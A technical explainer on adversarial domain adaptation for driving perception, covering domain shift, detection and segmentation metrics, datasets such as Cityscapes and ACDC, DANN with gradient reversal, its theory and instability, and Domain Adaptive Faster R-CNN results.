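# Adversarial feature alignment for driving perception, and where it fails across simulation, weather and sensors

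## Domain shift in driving perception and how it is measured

Adversarial feature alignment is a method for training neural networks to work in conditions for which nobody has labelled any data. Researchers have applied it to driving perception, the part of an automated vehicle's software that uses camera images and laser scans to locate cars and pedestrians and identify drivable surfaces. Perception networks learn from labelled examples, and they often lose accuracy on scenes that differ from those examples. Such a difference between the training data and the data encountered in use is usually called domain shift.

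Fog is a simple example of domain shift. In *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a standard object detector on clear-weather street photographs and tested it on photographs with artificial fog. The detector scored 18.8 out of 100, and 27.6 after feature alignment. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) tested a network that assigns a class to every pixel in real fog. The network, trained only on clear-weather photographs, scored 65.1 on clear-weather photographs (reported in the supplement) and 33.5 on foggy ones. Fog may not explain the whole drop, because the foggy images also came from a different camera and mostly from a different country.

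### Source, target and the rules of adaptation

The source domain is the setting that supplies the network's labelled training data, here clear weather. The target domain is the setting where the network must work, here fog. These terms describe roles in an experiment, so the same set of photographs can be the target when the source is video-game images and the source when the target is fog.

Unsupervised domain adaptation aims to make a model perform well on a target domain when training may use only labeled source data and unlabeled target data. This restriction reflects how much longer it takes to label driving images than to record them. A car with a camera can record hours of fog in a morning, but Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, needed more than an hour and a half to label and check a single clear-weather image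 pixel by pixel. Sakaridis and colleagues reported 3.3 hours for an image taken in fog, night, rain or snow.

In practice, researchers don't fully follow the last rule. Every method requires them to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In *Align and Distill*, Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024) point out that all published work on adapting object detectors, including their own, makes these choices using a labelled validation set from the target domain. They conclude that the published scores are an upper bound on what the methods can do. A team without target labels should expect somewhat lower scores.

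### Perception tasks and their scores

In 2D object detection, the network draws a box around each object in an image and assigns it a class and a confidence score. In semantic segmentation, it assigns a class such as road, car or sky to every pixel. In 3D object detection, it places a box around each object in the space around the vehicle, with a position and size in metres and a heading. Its input is either a set of images from several cameras or a scan from a LiDAR, a rotating laser that measures distances and returns them as a cloud of points.

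Scores for 2D detection are based on intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, a predicted box of the same size that sits 20 pixels too far to the right shares 4,000 pixels with it. Together the boxes cover 6,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.67. With an error of 40 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.43. At the common threshold of 0.5, the first prediction counts as correct and the second as a false alarm. In the second case, the car also counts as missed unless another box finds it.

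Average precision summarizes a detector's results for one class as the area under the curve of precision against recall. The curve comes from going down the list of detected boxes, from most to least confident, and recording at each step the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of true objects found so far). Suppose the test images contain four cars and the detector returns five boxes, which in order of confidence are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. Precision is 1, 1 and 0.75 at the three correct boxes, and the missed car contributes zero. Each car is a quarter of the recall, so the average precision is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) = 0.69, or 69 on the scale of 100 that most papers use. AP50 is average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, normally averaged over classes. Chen and colleagues report the same quantity as mAP.

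Average precision depends on the order of the confidences but not on their size. If all five boxes in the example had confidences between 0.95 and 0.99, in the same order, the score would still be 69. A high AP50 is therefore no evidence that a detector's confidence matches how often it is right.

Segmentation also uses intersection over union, measured in pixels. For each class, Cordts and colleagues compute IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to the class, FP the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN the number of the class's pixels it misses, all counted over the whole test set. For example, suppose a test set has 90 road pixels and 10 person pixels. If the network labels 4 person pixels as road and 2 road pixels as person, the IoU is 6 / (6 + 2 + 4) = 0.50 for person and 88 / (88 + 4 + 2) = 0.94 for road. The mean IoU (mIoU)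 is 0.72, although the network labelled 94 per cent of the pixels correctly. The mean gives a rare class the same weight as a common one. Within a class, though, large objects dominate, and a distant pedestrian a few pixels tall barely affects the result.

Overlap is a poor test for small objects in 3D. If a pedestrian takes up 60 centimetres of ground and the predicted box is 70 centimetres off to one side, the overlap is zero. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) therefore matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground. It computes average precision at limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and averages the results, so this pedestrian counts as missed at the strictest limit and as found at the other three. Average precision in nuScenes is thus a different quantity from AP50, and the two should not be ranked together.

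### The datasets

Game images are a popular source because the game engine already holds the information that human annotators would have to draw. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) recorded the traffic between *Grand Theft Auto V* and the graphics hardware, which let them recognise the same mesh or texture in different frames and reuse its label wherever it appeared. They labelled about 25,000 images in 49 hours and estimated that doing this by hand would take at least twelve person-years. Researchers call this dataset GTA5. In *Driving in the Matrix*, Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016) used the same game to make SIM10K, a dataset of 10,000 images with automatically generated boxes around the cars.

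Cityscapes, by Cordts and colleagues, is the usual real-world counterpart. It contains photographs from 50 cities, most of them German, and 5,000 of the images have fine pixel labels. Cordts and colleagues deliberately left out heavy rain and snow because they thought such conditions need their own datasets. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes the older KITTI dataset, which they recorded with stereo cameras and a 64-beam LiDAR in and around Karlsruhe, during the daytime on five days in autumn 2011.

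Game images can be a better training source than a real dataset. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues also rendered larger sets, and a detector trained on 50,000 game images beat one trained on Cityscapes when both were tested on KITTI. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the Cityscapes detector had only 2,975 training images, with boxes fitted around coarse outlines. The result still suggests that quantity and variety can make up for an artificial look.

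For bad weather the most common test is Foggy Cityscapes, which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, made by computing fog onto Cityscapes photographs. Each pixel of the foggy image is a mixture:

I = R·t + L·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βℓ)

Here R is the colour in the clear photograph, L the colour of the light scattered by the fog, ℓ the distance to the object in metres and β the thickness of the fog. The share of the original colour that remains, t, falls exponentially with distance. Visibility is by convention the distance at which t reaches 5 per cent, which is about 600, 300 and 150 metres for the three commonly used values of β (0.005, 0.01 and 0.02). The formula assumes daylight and uniform fog, but real fog can occur at night or vary in density.

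For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues drove through Switzerland in real fog, rain and snow and at night, and selected about 1,000 images of each condition. They also drove the same routes in clear daylight, so each image is paired with a clear one taken from nearly the same viewpoint. ACDC uses the Cityscapes classes. nuScenes adds radar and LiDAR. It contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras, five radars and a 32-beam LiDAR. Of its labelled frames, 19.4 per cent show rain and 11.6 per cent were recorded at night.

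| Dataset | Images or scans | Bad weather or night | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | simulated | none real | every pixel |
| SIM10K | simulated | simulated fog, rain, haze, night | boxes around cars |
| Cityscapes | real | none | every pixel, single people and vehicles |
| Foggy Cityscapes | real photographs | computed fog | copied from Cityscapes |
| KITTI | real, with LiDAR | none | boxes |
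| ACDC | real | real fog, rain, snow, night | every pixel |
| nuScenes | real, with LiDAR and radar | real rain, night | 3D boxes |

### How two domains can differ

A domain is a joint distribution p(x, y) over inputs x, such as images, and their correct labels y. It factors as p(x)·p(y | x) or as p(y)·p(x | y), and a shift can come from a change in any of these factors.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct answer for any given input, p(y | x), stays the same. Chen and colleagues base their method on this assumption, which means that the same image should produce the same detections whichever domain it comes from. Foggy Cityscapes is close to a pure example, because its labels are copied from Cityscapes and only the look of the images has changed. Even there, the assumption holds less well for distant objects. In the thickest fog, a car 150 metres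 away keeps 5 per cent of its colour, so its pixels are nearly the same grey as those of a building at that range, although the two have different labels.

Label shift is a change in how common the classes are, p(y), while the appearance of each class stays the same. Cityscapes has 7.0 people and 11.8 vehicles per image, while KITTI, with its quieter suburban streets, has 0.8 and 4.1. Such differences matter most when an object is hard to identify. Suppose a person is twice as likely as a post to appear as a dim upright shape. If people and posts are equally common, such a shape is twice as likely to be a person, but if posts outnumber people ten to one, it is five times as likely to be a post. A network trained where posts are that common will therefore miss people where the two are equally common.

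Snow causes conditional shift, which is a change in the relation between input and label. Asphalt and paving differ in colour and texture in summer, but both are white under snow, so a white surface that a clear-weather network has learned to classify as a wall or a van may be road or sidewalk. More training does not fully remove the ambiguity. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained separate networks with labels for each condition, the snow network had the lowest IoU for sidewalk, 70.9 against 75.9 to 77.4 for the others. They attribute this to the similar look of road and sidewalk under snow.

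Labelling rules can also shift the relation between images and labels. Cityscapes annotators marked unclear regions as void, and void pixels do not count towards the score. ACDC annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the bad-weather image, then used the matching clear-weather image and the video to fill in the rest. A black patch in a night image can therefore be labelled "building" in ACDC, where the Cityscapes rule would have made it void.

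Most real pairs of domains combine several kinds of shift. KITTI and Cityscapes, for example, differ in cameras and image shape as well as in the number of pedestrians. Unlabelled target images show how the inputs have changed, but further assumptions are needed to tell whether the correct label for a given input has also changed.

### The source-only model and the oracle

A score on the target domain means little alone, so papers report it alongside the scores of two reference models. The source-only model trains only on source data, while the oracle trains on labelled target data, which adaptation methods are not allowed to use. Kay and colleagues describe these as the lower and upper bounds between which an adaptation method's score should fall. The comparison is fair only if all the models share the same network, pre-training and image augmentation. Kay and colleagues found that many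 published baselines did not meet this condition.

On all of ACDC, the source-only model from the fog example scores 38.0 mIoU, and the oracle, which has the same network design, scores 55.3. An adapted model that scored 46.7 would have closed half of the gap.

Neither number is fixed. The oracle's score rises with the number of labels. Sakaridis and colleagues obtained 47.1 with 100 labelled images, 49.3 with 200 and 55.3 with all 1,600. The oracle is also not a strict upper limit. In fog, an oracle trained on the foggy images alone reached 52.2, and one that also trained on night, rain and snow reached 54.5. When a paper reports that adaptation has matched the oracle, the first thing to check is how many labels the oracle had.

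The gap also varies widely between classes. From the source-only model to the oracle, IoU rises from 44.2 to 92.5 for sky and from 26.2 to 62.3 for sidewalk, but only from 43.1 to 51.1 for person and from 26.2 to 26.5 for motorcycle. Sky, sidewalk and building together account for about a third of the total difference in mIoU, so a method can improve considerably on this benchmark without segmenting people any better.

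## How adversarial training makes features hard to tell apart

The early layers of a perception network turn an image into features, and its last layers turn the features into labels. Fog changes the features, so the last layers receive inputs unlike any in their training. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to train the early layers to reduce this difference. Its domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) includes a domain discriminator, a small network that learns to predict from the features which domain an image came from, such as clear weather or fog. Training aims to produce features on which the discriminator does no better than chance.

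### Three networks and two losses

DANN has three parts. The feature extractor, with weights θ_f, takes an image from either domain and computes its features. The label predictor, with weights θ_y, takes the features and returns a probability for each class. The domain discriminator, with weights θ_d, takes the same features and returns the probability that the image came from the target domain. The discriminator is used only during training, so the adapted network needs no more computation to run than the original.

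The label loss L_y is the negative logarithm of the probability that the label predictor gives to the correct class. It requires labels, so only source images contribute. The domain loss L_d is the negative logarithm of the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct domain. Every image contributes to it, because each image's domain is known. A discriminator that gives the correct domain a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that always gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

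| Part | Receives | Direction of its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | images from both domains | lower label loss, higher domain loss |
| Label predictor | features of source images | lower label loss |
| Domain discriminator | features of images from both domains | lower domain loss |

Ganin and colleagues combine the two losses in one objective:

E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ·L_d(θ_f, θ_d)

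Here L_y is an average over the source images, L_d is the average over the source images plus the average over the target images, and λ sets how much alignment counts relative to the source task. Training looks for a saddle point, where θ_f and θ_y minimise E while θ_d maximises it. The domain loss enters with a minus sign, so maximising E over θ_d makes the discriminator better, and minimising E over θ_f makes its job harder. With a learning rate μ, the three update rules are:

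θ_y ← θ_y − μ·∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μ·λ·∂L_d/∂θ_d

θ_f ← θ_f − μ·(∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ·∂L_d/∂θ_f)

Only the minus sign in the last rule is unusual. With a plus sign, the feature extractor would learn features that make the two domains easier for the discriminator to separate.

### The gradient reversal layer

Deep-learning software computes gradients by passing them backwards from the loss through each layer in turn, and it normally moves all weights so as to reduce the loss. To obtain the minus sign without changing the software, Ganin and colleagues insert a gradient reversal layer R between the features and the discriminator:

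forward: R(x) = x

backward: dR/dx = −I, where I is the identity matrix

No ordinary function has both properties, but a programmer can define a layer's forward and backward steps separately. The layer has no weights. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced it, in a version that also multiplies the gradient by λ.

Ganin and colleagues trained on batches of 128 images, half from each domain. With clear weather as the source and fog as the target, one batch would go through these steps:

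1. The feature extractor computes features for all 128 images.
2. The label predictor turns the features of the 64 clear images into class probabilities. Comparing these with the labels gives L_y.
3. The features of all 128 images pass unchanged through the reversal layer to the discriminator, whose answers give L_d.
4. The gradient of L_y travels back through the label predictor into the feature extractor. The gradient of L_d travels back through the discriminator with its normal sign, then changes sign in the reversal layer and continues, scaled by λ, into the feature extractor.
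5. The optimizer updates all three sets of weights. For the feature extractor it uses the sum of the two gradients.

Suppose a single feature measures local contrast and averages 2 in clear images and 1 in fog, and the discriminator has learned that low values mean fog. Ordinary gradient descent on the domain loss would lower the value for a foggy image, making it easier to identify as foggy. The reversed gradient raises the value for foggy images and lowers it for clear ones, which brings the two domains closer together. If the label predictor needs high contrast to recognise cars in clear images, the label loss pushes the clear-image values back up, and λ controls the balance between the two losses.

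### Why λ starts at zero

The discriminator begins with random weights, so its first gradients carry little information about how the domains differ. At full strength they would disturb the features just as the source task begins to shape them. Ganin and colleagues therefore raise λ gradually:

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

where p is the share of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point. The schedule applies only to the feature extractor. The discriminator trains with λ = 1 throughout, so it learns as fast as the label predictor.

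The factor 10 was fixed without tuning. In smaller experiments on text, λ was tuned by reverse validation, which needs no target labels. A first model adapts from source to target and predicts labels for the target data. A second model trains on those predicted labels and adapts back to the source, where its predictions can be checked against the true labels. The λ that gives the lowest error in this check is chosen.

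### The theory behind the method

The case for matching features comes from a theorem about how far a classifier's error can rise when the data change. It relies on a distance between distributions called the H-divergence. Let H be a class of classifiers that answer 0 or 1, such as all linear ones. The H-divergence between the source S and the target T is

d_H(S, T) = 2 · sup |P_S[h(x) = 1] − P_T[h(x) = 1]|

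where the supremum (sup), in effect the maximum, runs over all classifiers h in H. The distance is large if some classifier in H answers 1 much more often in one domain than in the other. Such a classifier is a domain discriminator, so its error rates give the distance. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that, measured on samples of the two domains,

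d_H = 2 · (1 − (e_S + e_T))

where e_S and e_T are the error rates on the two domains of the discriminator in H for which their sum is smallest. If this discriminator errs on 5 per cent of the images in each domain, the distance is 2(1 − 0.10) = 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. If it errs on 50 per cent of each, the distance is 2(1 − 1) = 0, and no classifier in H can separate the domains at all.

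For any classifier h in H, Ben-David and colleagues then bound the target error ε_T(h) by three terms:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d_HΔH(S, T) + C

The first term is the error on the source. The second is half of a related divergence, computed with functions that mark where two classifiers in H disagree. The third, C, is the lowest joint error (source error plus target error) that any single classifier in H can reach. Estimating the terms from finite samples adds a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

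The proof compares h with g, the best joint classifier. On target images, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. The rate at which they disagree differs between the domains by at most half the divergence. On source images, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus half the divergence plus C, the sum of g's errors on both domains. With a source error of 4 per cent, a divergence of 0.2 and a C of 3 per cent, the target error is at most 17 per cent. With a divergence of 1.8, the limit rises to 97 per cent, which is too high to be useful.

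DANN training acts only on the first two terms. The label loss reduces the source error, and the reversed gradient reduces the divergence. Nothing in the objective controls C, which cannot be measured without target labels. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that C can grow as the features align.

The link to the theorem is also looser than it looks from the formulas. Ganin and Lempitsky show that the best discriminator bounds the divergence term from above if the discriminator class can express every disagreement between two label predictors. In practice the discriminator was a network of two or three layers, a choice that Ganin and colleagues call arbitrary. Finding the best discriminator is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers, so a trained one may make the domains look closer than they are.

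An early experiment shows that both terms matter. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues moved a program that assigns parts of speech to words from financial news to biomedical abstracts, and compared three kinds of features. The original features had an estimated divergence of 1.796 and gave a target error of 25.3 per cent. Random combinations of these features cut the divergence to 0.223 but destroyed much of the information about grammar, and the error rose to 56.1 per cent. A third set, built from words used in similar ways in both kinds of text, had a divergence of 0.211 and an error of 21.6 per cent.

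Low divergence is not necessary for transfer either. On product reviews, Ganin and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that features from a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore corrupted inputs, had a higher divergence than the raw data, although they helped with transfer. They remark that this seems to contradict the theory, but the theorem only sets an upper limit on the error, and the actual error can be much lower.

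### The first image results

Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on small images of digits and traffic signs. MNIST contains handwritten digits on a plain background, and MNIST-M contains the same digits blended into colour photographs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last column shows what share of the gap DANN closed between the source-only model and the oracle.

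| Source → target | Source-only | DANN | Oracle | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 | 56 |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 80 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 | 43 |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 | 46 |

These were large gains in 2015 for a method that used no target labels. The adapted sign classifier still misclassified about one sign in nine, while the oracle misclassified one in 500. The size of the gain was also uncertain. Ganin and Lempitsky had reported that the method closed 58, 66, 29 and 57 per cent of the gap for the same four pairs, so the figures in two papers with the same lead author differ by up to 14 percentage points.

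Adaptation from MNIST to SVHN failed to improve on the source-only model, which reached about 25 per cent accuracy. Ganin and colleagues point out that SVHN is the more diverse dataset. A network trained on it computed fairly similar features for both domains before adaptation, whereas a network trained on MNIST computed clearly different ones. Alignment seems to need some initial overlap between the two domains' features, which favours a varied source dataset over a uniform one.

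### Why training is unstable

The method depends on a balance between the discriminator and the feature extractor. If the discriminator is too strong, the extractor stops receiving a useful signal. With the usual discriminator, the gradient from each image is proportional to the probability assigned to the wrong domain. This factor falls from 0.4 when the discriminator is 60 per cent sure of the correct domain to 0.01 when it is 99 per cent sure. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, note that the discriminator learns quickly early in training, so the gradient can vanish when the domains differ most. Raising λ hardly helps, since it multiplies a number close to zero.

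A discriminator that is too weak causes the opposite problem. Its gradient is large enough but reflects only the differences it has found so far, and its loss understates the distance between the domains. *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a dilemma in which either the estimate of the divergence is inaccurate or the gradient vanishes. The paper also finds that overconfident discriminators make the gradient oscillate. The gradient from each image is multiplied by a factor close to 0 when such a discriminator classifies the image's domain correctly, and close to 1 when it classifies it wrongly.

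Training may fail to settle even when the feature extractor and domain classifier are well balanced, because gradient descent is designed for minimisation and DANN training requires finding a saddle point. A simple example is the function x·y, which has a saddle point at x = y = 0, with x updated to lower the function and y updated to raise it. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, one simultaneous step gives x = 1 and y = 0.1, which is slightly further from the saddle point, and every later step increases the distance. For a simplified DANN, Zhang and colleagues find no guarantee of convergence when both sides update at once. If the updates alternate, training can converge, but only with a small enough learning rate.

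Several remedies change the training procedure but keep the objective's purpose. In *Domain Adversarial Training*, Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) replaced gradient descent with Runge–Kutta solvers, which combine several trial gradients in each step. This improved results by up to 3.5 per cent with less than half the training iterations. Zhang and colleagues soften the domain labels, for example from 0 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.9, so that training does not push the discriminator towards certainty. This also suits data in which some images could belong to either domain, such as a photograph from a foggy drive taken where the fog had lifted. On rotated handwritten digits, softer labels raised average accuracy from 52.1 to 62.1 per cent.

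### What a fooled discriminator proves

A rise in the domain loss to 0.69 doesn't prove that the features match, because the discriminator may be too limited to find the remaining difference. Zhao and colleagues give the extreme case in which every available discriminator either always answers 0 or always answers 1, so the H-divergence is zero for any two distributions. They also note that no discriminator can tell the domains apart if the features are the same for every image, although the label loss normally prevents this.

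A discriminator loss far above 0.69 doesn't mean the features are better aligned. *UDALM* (2021), a study of adapting the language model BERT to new kinds of text, points out that a model can satisfy the adversarial loss by making source examples look like target examples and vice versa. The discriminator is then wrong every time, but reversing its answers would separate the domains perfectly.

A better test is to freeze the features and train a new discriminator. Ganin and colleagues did this for product reviews. They split the feature vectors into two halves, trained a range of new classifiers on one half and used the lowest error on the other half to estimate the divergence. If a new discriminator misclassifies 20 per cent of each domain, the divergence is at least about 1.2, regardless of the original discriminator's error. Testing on the second half is essential because in high dimensions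 a discriminator can separate two finite samples from the same distribution.

Source and target features can be hard to tell apart and still be wrongly matched. According to *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018), if the two domains do not overlap, a sufficiently flexible feature extractor can transform the target images arbitrarily and still reproduce the distribution of source features. In the *UDALM* experiments, adversarial training brought the features of the two domains close together, but the adapted model did worse than the source-only model.

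### Other ways to align features

Tzeng and colleagues changed both the architecture and the loss. Their method, adversarial discriminative domain adaptation (ADDA), first trains a feature extractor and a classifier on the source data. It then freezes both, makes a copy of the extractor for target images and trains only the copy. Separate extractors can process day and night images, for example, more differently than a shared one could, but a vehicle would need a way to select the right extractor.

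To avoid vanishing gradients, ADDA trains the target extractor with inverted domain labels, which mark target images as source images. Suppose the discriminator is 99 per cent sure that an image is from the target. Under gradient reversal, the gradient passed back to the extractor is scaled by 0.01. With the inverted label, it is scaled by 0.99, because the discriminator's answer now counts as almost entirely wrong. *Semi-Supervised Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2021), which extends ADDA, still warns that a loss of 0.0 on either side means training has failed.

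In transfer from USPS to MNIST, both sets of handwritten digits, ADDA reached 90.1 per cent accuracy, against 73.0 for gradient reversal. From SVHN to MNIST the difference was small, 76.0 against 73.9. In a harder test, from colour photographs of household objects to depth images, ADDA raised accuracy from 13.9 to 21.1 per cent, while a model trained on labelled depth images reached 46.8. Accuracy stayed at zero for three classes that the model trained only on colour photographs never recognised.

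Maximum classifier discrepancy, by Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, has no domain discriminator. Saito and colleagues object that a discriminator ignores the boundaries between classes, so alignment can leave target features in ambiguous positions near them. They attach two classifiers to one feature extractor and repeat three steps:

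- **Step A** trains all three networks on labelled source images.
- **Step B** freezes the extractor and trains the classifiers to disagree as much as possible on target images while remaining correct on source images.
- **Step C** freezes the classifiers and trains the extractor to reduce their disagreement.

The disagreement is the average absolute difference between the two sets of class probabilities. If one classifier gives a target image 0.9 for car and 0.1 for truck, and the other gives 0.3 and 0.7, the disagreement is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6. The classifiers disagree little on target images that resemble source images, so step C moves the features of the other target images to where both classifiers give similar probabilities. The procedure closely follows the three-term bound, because the bound's divergence term also measures how much two classifiers can disagree.

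A third approach avoids adversarial training by minimising maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the average features of the two domains, along with the label loss. This removes the need to balance two competing networks, but someone must choose in advance which statistics to compare. If a feature is −1 or 1 equally often in the source and always 0 in the target, both averages are 0 and so is the distance, although the domains do not overlap. The squared feature averages 1 in the source and 0 in the target, so comparing those averages reveals the difference. More elaborate versions therefore use kernels, functions that implicitly compare many such statistics at once.

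Saito and colleagues compared all three approaches on VisDA, which has 12 classes and uses rendered 3D models as the source and real photographs as the target. The table shows the mean accuracy over all classes and the accuracy for four classes that matter in traffic, both in per cent. The results for maximum classifier discrepancy are from its best setting.

| Method | Mean | Car | Person | Bus | Truck |
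|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 52.4 | 59.1 | 31.2 | 61.9 | 8.5 |
| MMD | 61.1 | 42.0 | 53.1 | 76.5 | 20.7 |
| DANN | 57.4 | 44.3 | 28.6 | 82.8 | 7.8 |
| Maximum classifier discrepancy | 71.9 | 64.0 | 76.9 | 83.7 | 25.8 |

DANN improved the mean by 5 points and recognition of buses by 21, but it lost 15 points on cars and about 3 on people. MMD lost even more on cars. Both methods match the overall distributions without regard to class, so neither can detect when car features have moved to the wrong side of a boundary.

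## Aligning features in object detectors

An image classifier computes one set of features for the whole image, and a domain discriminator can compare those features directly. A street photograph given to a detector may contain ten cars, two distant pedestrians and large areas of road, wall and sky. If the discriminator treats all of this alike, most of its training signal comes from the background. Training may also align the wrong things, such as the features of a foggy wall with those of a clear-weather van. *Adapting Object Detectors via Selective Cross-Domain Alignment* (Zhu, Pang and colleagues, 2019) attributes the weakness of earlier methods to aligning whole images when detection depends on the local regions that may contain objects.

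Most work on the problem starts from Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. Its backbone, a stack of convolutional layers, turns the image into a feature map, a grid with one feature vector per position. A region proposal network then scans the map and proposes boxes that probably contain an object of some kind. For each proposed box, the detector pools the features inside it into a fixed-length vector, which the last layers use to assign a class and correct the box. Fog can cause errors at both stages. The first may propose no box for a dim car, or a badly placed one, and the second may assign the car the wrong class.

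### Two discriminators and a consistency loss

Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN, the 2018 method of Chen and colleagues, adds two domain discriminators to this detector, each behind a gradient reversal layer.

The image-level discriminator classifies each position on the feature map separately. Each position corresponds to a patch of the image, so the discriminator learns to distinguish foggy patches from clear ones. Differences in lighting, style or scale affect every patch, so it can detect them without whole-image features. Classifying patches also makes up for small training batches, which hold only two images, one per domain, because high-resolution images fill a graphics card's memory. A backbone that shrinks each side 16-fold turns a 1,000 by 500 pixel image into about 1,900 positions, each a training example for the discriminator.

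The image-level loss, L_img, is the DANN domain loss summed over all positions and images, where p_uv is the discriminator's predicted probability that the patch at position (u, v) comes from the target domain. The instance-level discriminator receives the pooled vector of each proposed box. Its loss, L_ins, has the same form, with p_j for box j in place of p_uv, and is meant to reduce differences between the domains in the appearance, size and viewpoint of objects.

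A third loss ties the two discriminators together. For each box it measures the distance between the average patch probability in the image and the probability for the box:

L_cst = Σ |mean(p_uv) − p_j|

If the patches of an image average 0.7 and one of its boxes gets 0.4, that box adds 0.3. The total loss is

L = L_det + λ·(L_img + L_ins + L_cst), with λ = 0.1

where L_det is the ordinary detection loss, computed on source images only. The plus signs are correct because the reversal layers flip the gradients of L_img and L_ins on their way into the detector. The consistency loss is not part of the contest: as the survey *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) points out, the detector and the discriminators both minimise it.

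### What the derivation assumes

Chen and colleagues justify the design with a short probabilistic argument. Let I be the features of an image, B a box and C the class of the object in it. The joint distribution factors as

P(C, B, I) = P(C, B | I)·P(I)

Chen and colleagues assume covariate shift, meaning that P(C, B | I) is the same in both domains and only P(I) can differ. Under this assumption, aligning the image-level features removes the whole shift. The joint distribution P(C, B, I) can also be factored as P(C | B, I)·P(B, I), which gives a parallel argument for aligning the features of boxes.

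In theory, one level would be enough. Since P(B, I) = P(B | I)·P(I), perfect alignment of the images implies perfect alignment of the boxes, provided that P(B | I) does not depend on the domain. In practice, image alignment is imperfect, and the region proposal network learns P(B | I) from source boxes alone. The consistency loss addresses this bias. With D as the domain of the image, Bayes' theorem gives

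P(D | B, I)·P(B | I) = P(B | D, I)·P(D | I)

The instance-level discriminator estimates P(D | B, I), and the image-level one estimates P(D | I). If the two are equal, they cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving P(B | I) = P(B | D, I), so the predicted boxes no longer depend on the domain.

The assumption that P(C, B | I) is the same in both domains depends on the features, which change during training. If alignment gives a foggy wall and a clear van the same features, P(C, B | I) differs between the domains, and no term in the loss measures this difference. Making the discriminators agree can also be the wrong goal. In a foggy image, a car ten metres away looks almost as it would in clear weather, so its predicted probability of coming from the foggy domain should be lower than the image average.

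### Three experiments

Chen and colleagues tested changes from game images to real ones, from clear weather to fog, and from one camera to another. They measured AP50 on the target domain. Cityscapes has no bounding boxes, so they drew the tightest rectangle around each labelled object.

- **Game to real.** The source was SIM10K, with 58,701 labelled cars. The target was Cityscapes, with 2,975 images for adaptation and 500 for testing. Only cars counted, because SIM10K labels nothing else.
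- **Clear to fog.** The source was Cityscapes and the target Foggy Cityscapes, with eight classes.
- **Camera to camera.** KITTI and Cityscapes served in turn as source and target, again for cars only. The same 7,481 KITTI images served for adaptation and evaluation, so with KITTI as the target the detector had already trained on the test images, though without their labels.

| Alignment | SIM10K → Cityscapes | Cityscapes → Foggy | KITTI → Cityscapes | Cityscapes → KITTI |
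|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source-only) | 30.1 | 18.8 | 30.2 | 53.5 |
| Image level | 33.0 | 25.7 | 36.6 | 60.9 |
| Instance level | 35.8 | 26.3 | 34.6 | 57.6 |
| Both levels | 37.9 | 26.6 | 37.3 | 62.7 |
| Both, with consistency | 39.0 | 27.6 | 38.5 | 64.1 |

The full method gained between 8 and 11 points in every test. In fog, scores rose for all eight classes, from 27.1 to 40.5 for cars and from 17.8 to 25.0 for people.

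Whether image-level or instance-level alignment helps more depends on the domain shift. Instance-level alignment gained about twice as much as image-level alignment on game images, where the cars themselves look artificial. Image-level alignment did better when the shift was between cameras. In fog, the two gained 7.5 and 6.9 points separately but only 7.8 together, so they seem to correct mostly the same errors.

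Chen and colleagues also isolated the effect of image scale, which often changes with the camera. They kept the KITTI training images at 500 pixels on the shorter side, resized the Cityscapes images to between 200 and 1,000 pixels, and used a smaller backbone to save time. The source-only detector lost much of its accuracy when the scales differed. Image-level alignment withstood the change better than instance-level alignment, and combining the two worked best at every scale. Their explanation is that a change of scale affects the whole image and displaces the proposed boxes, so the instance-level discriminator receives features from the wrong places.

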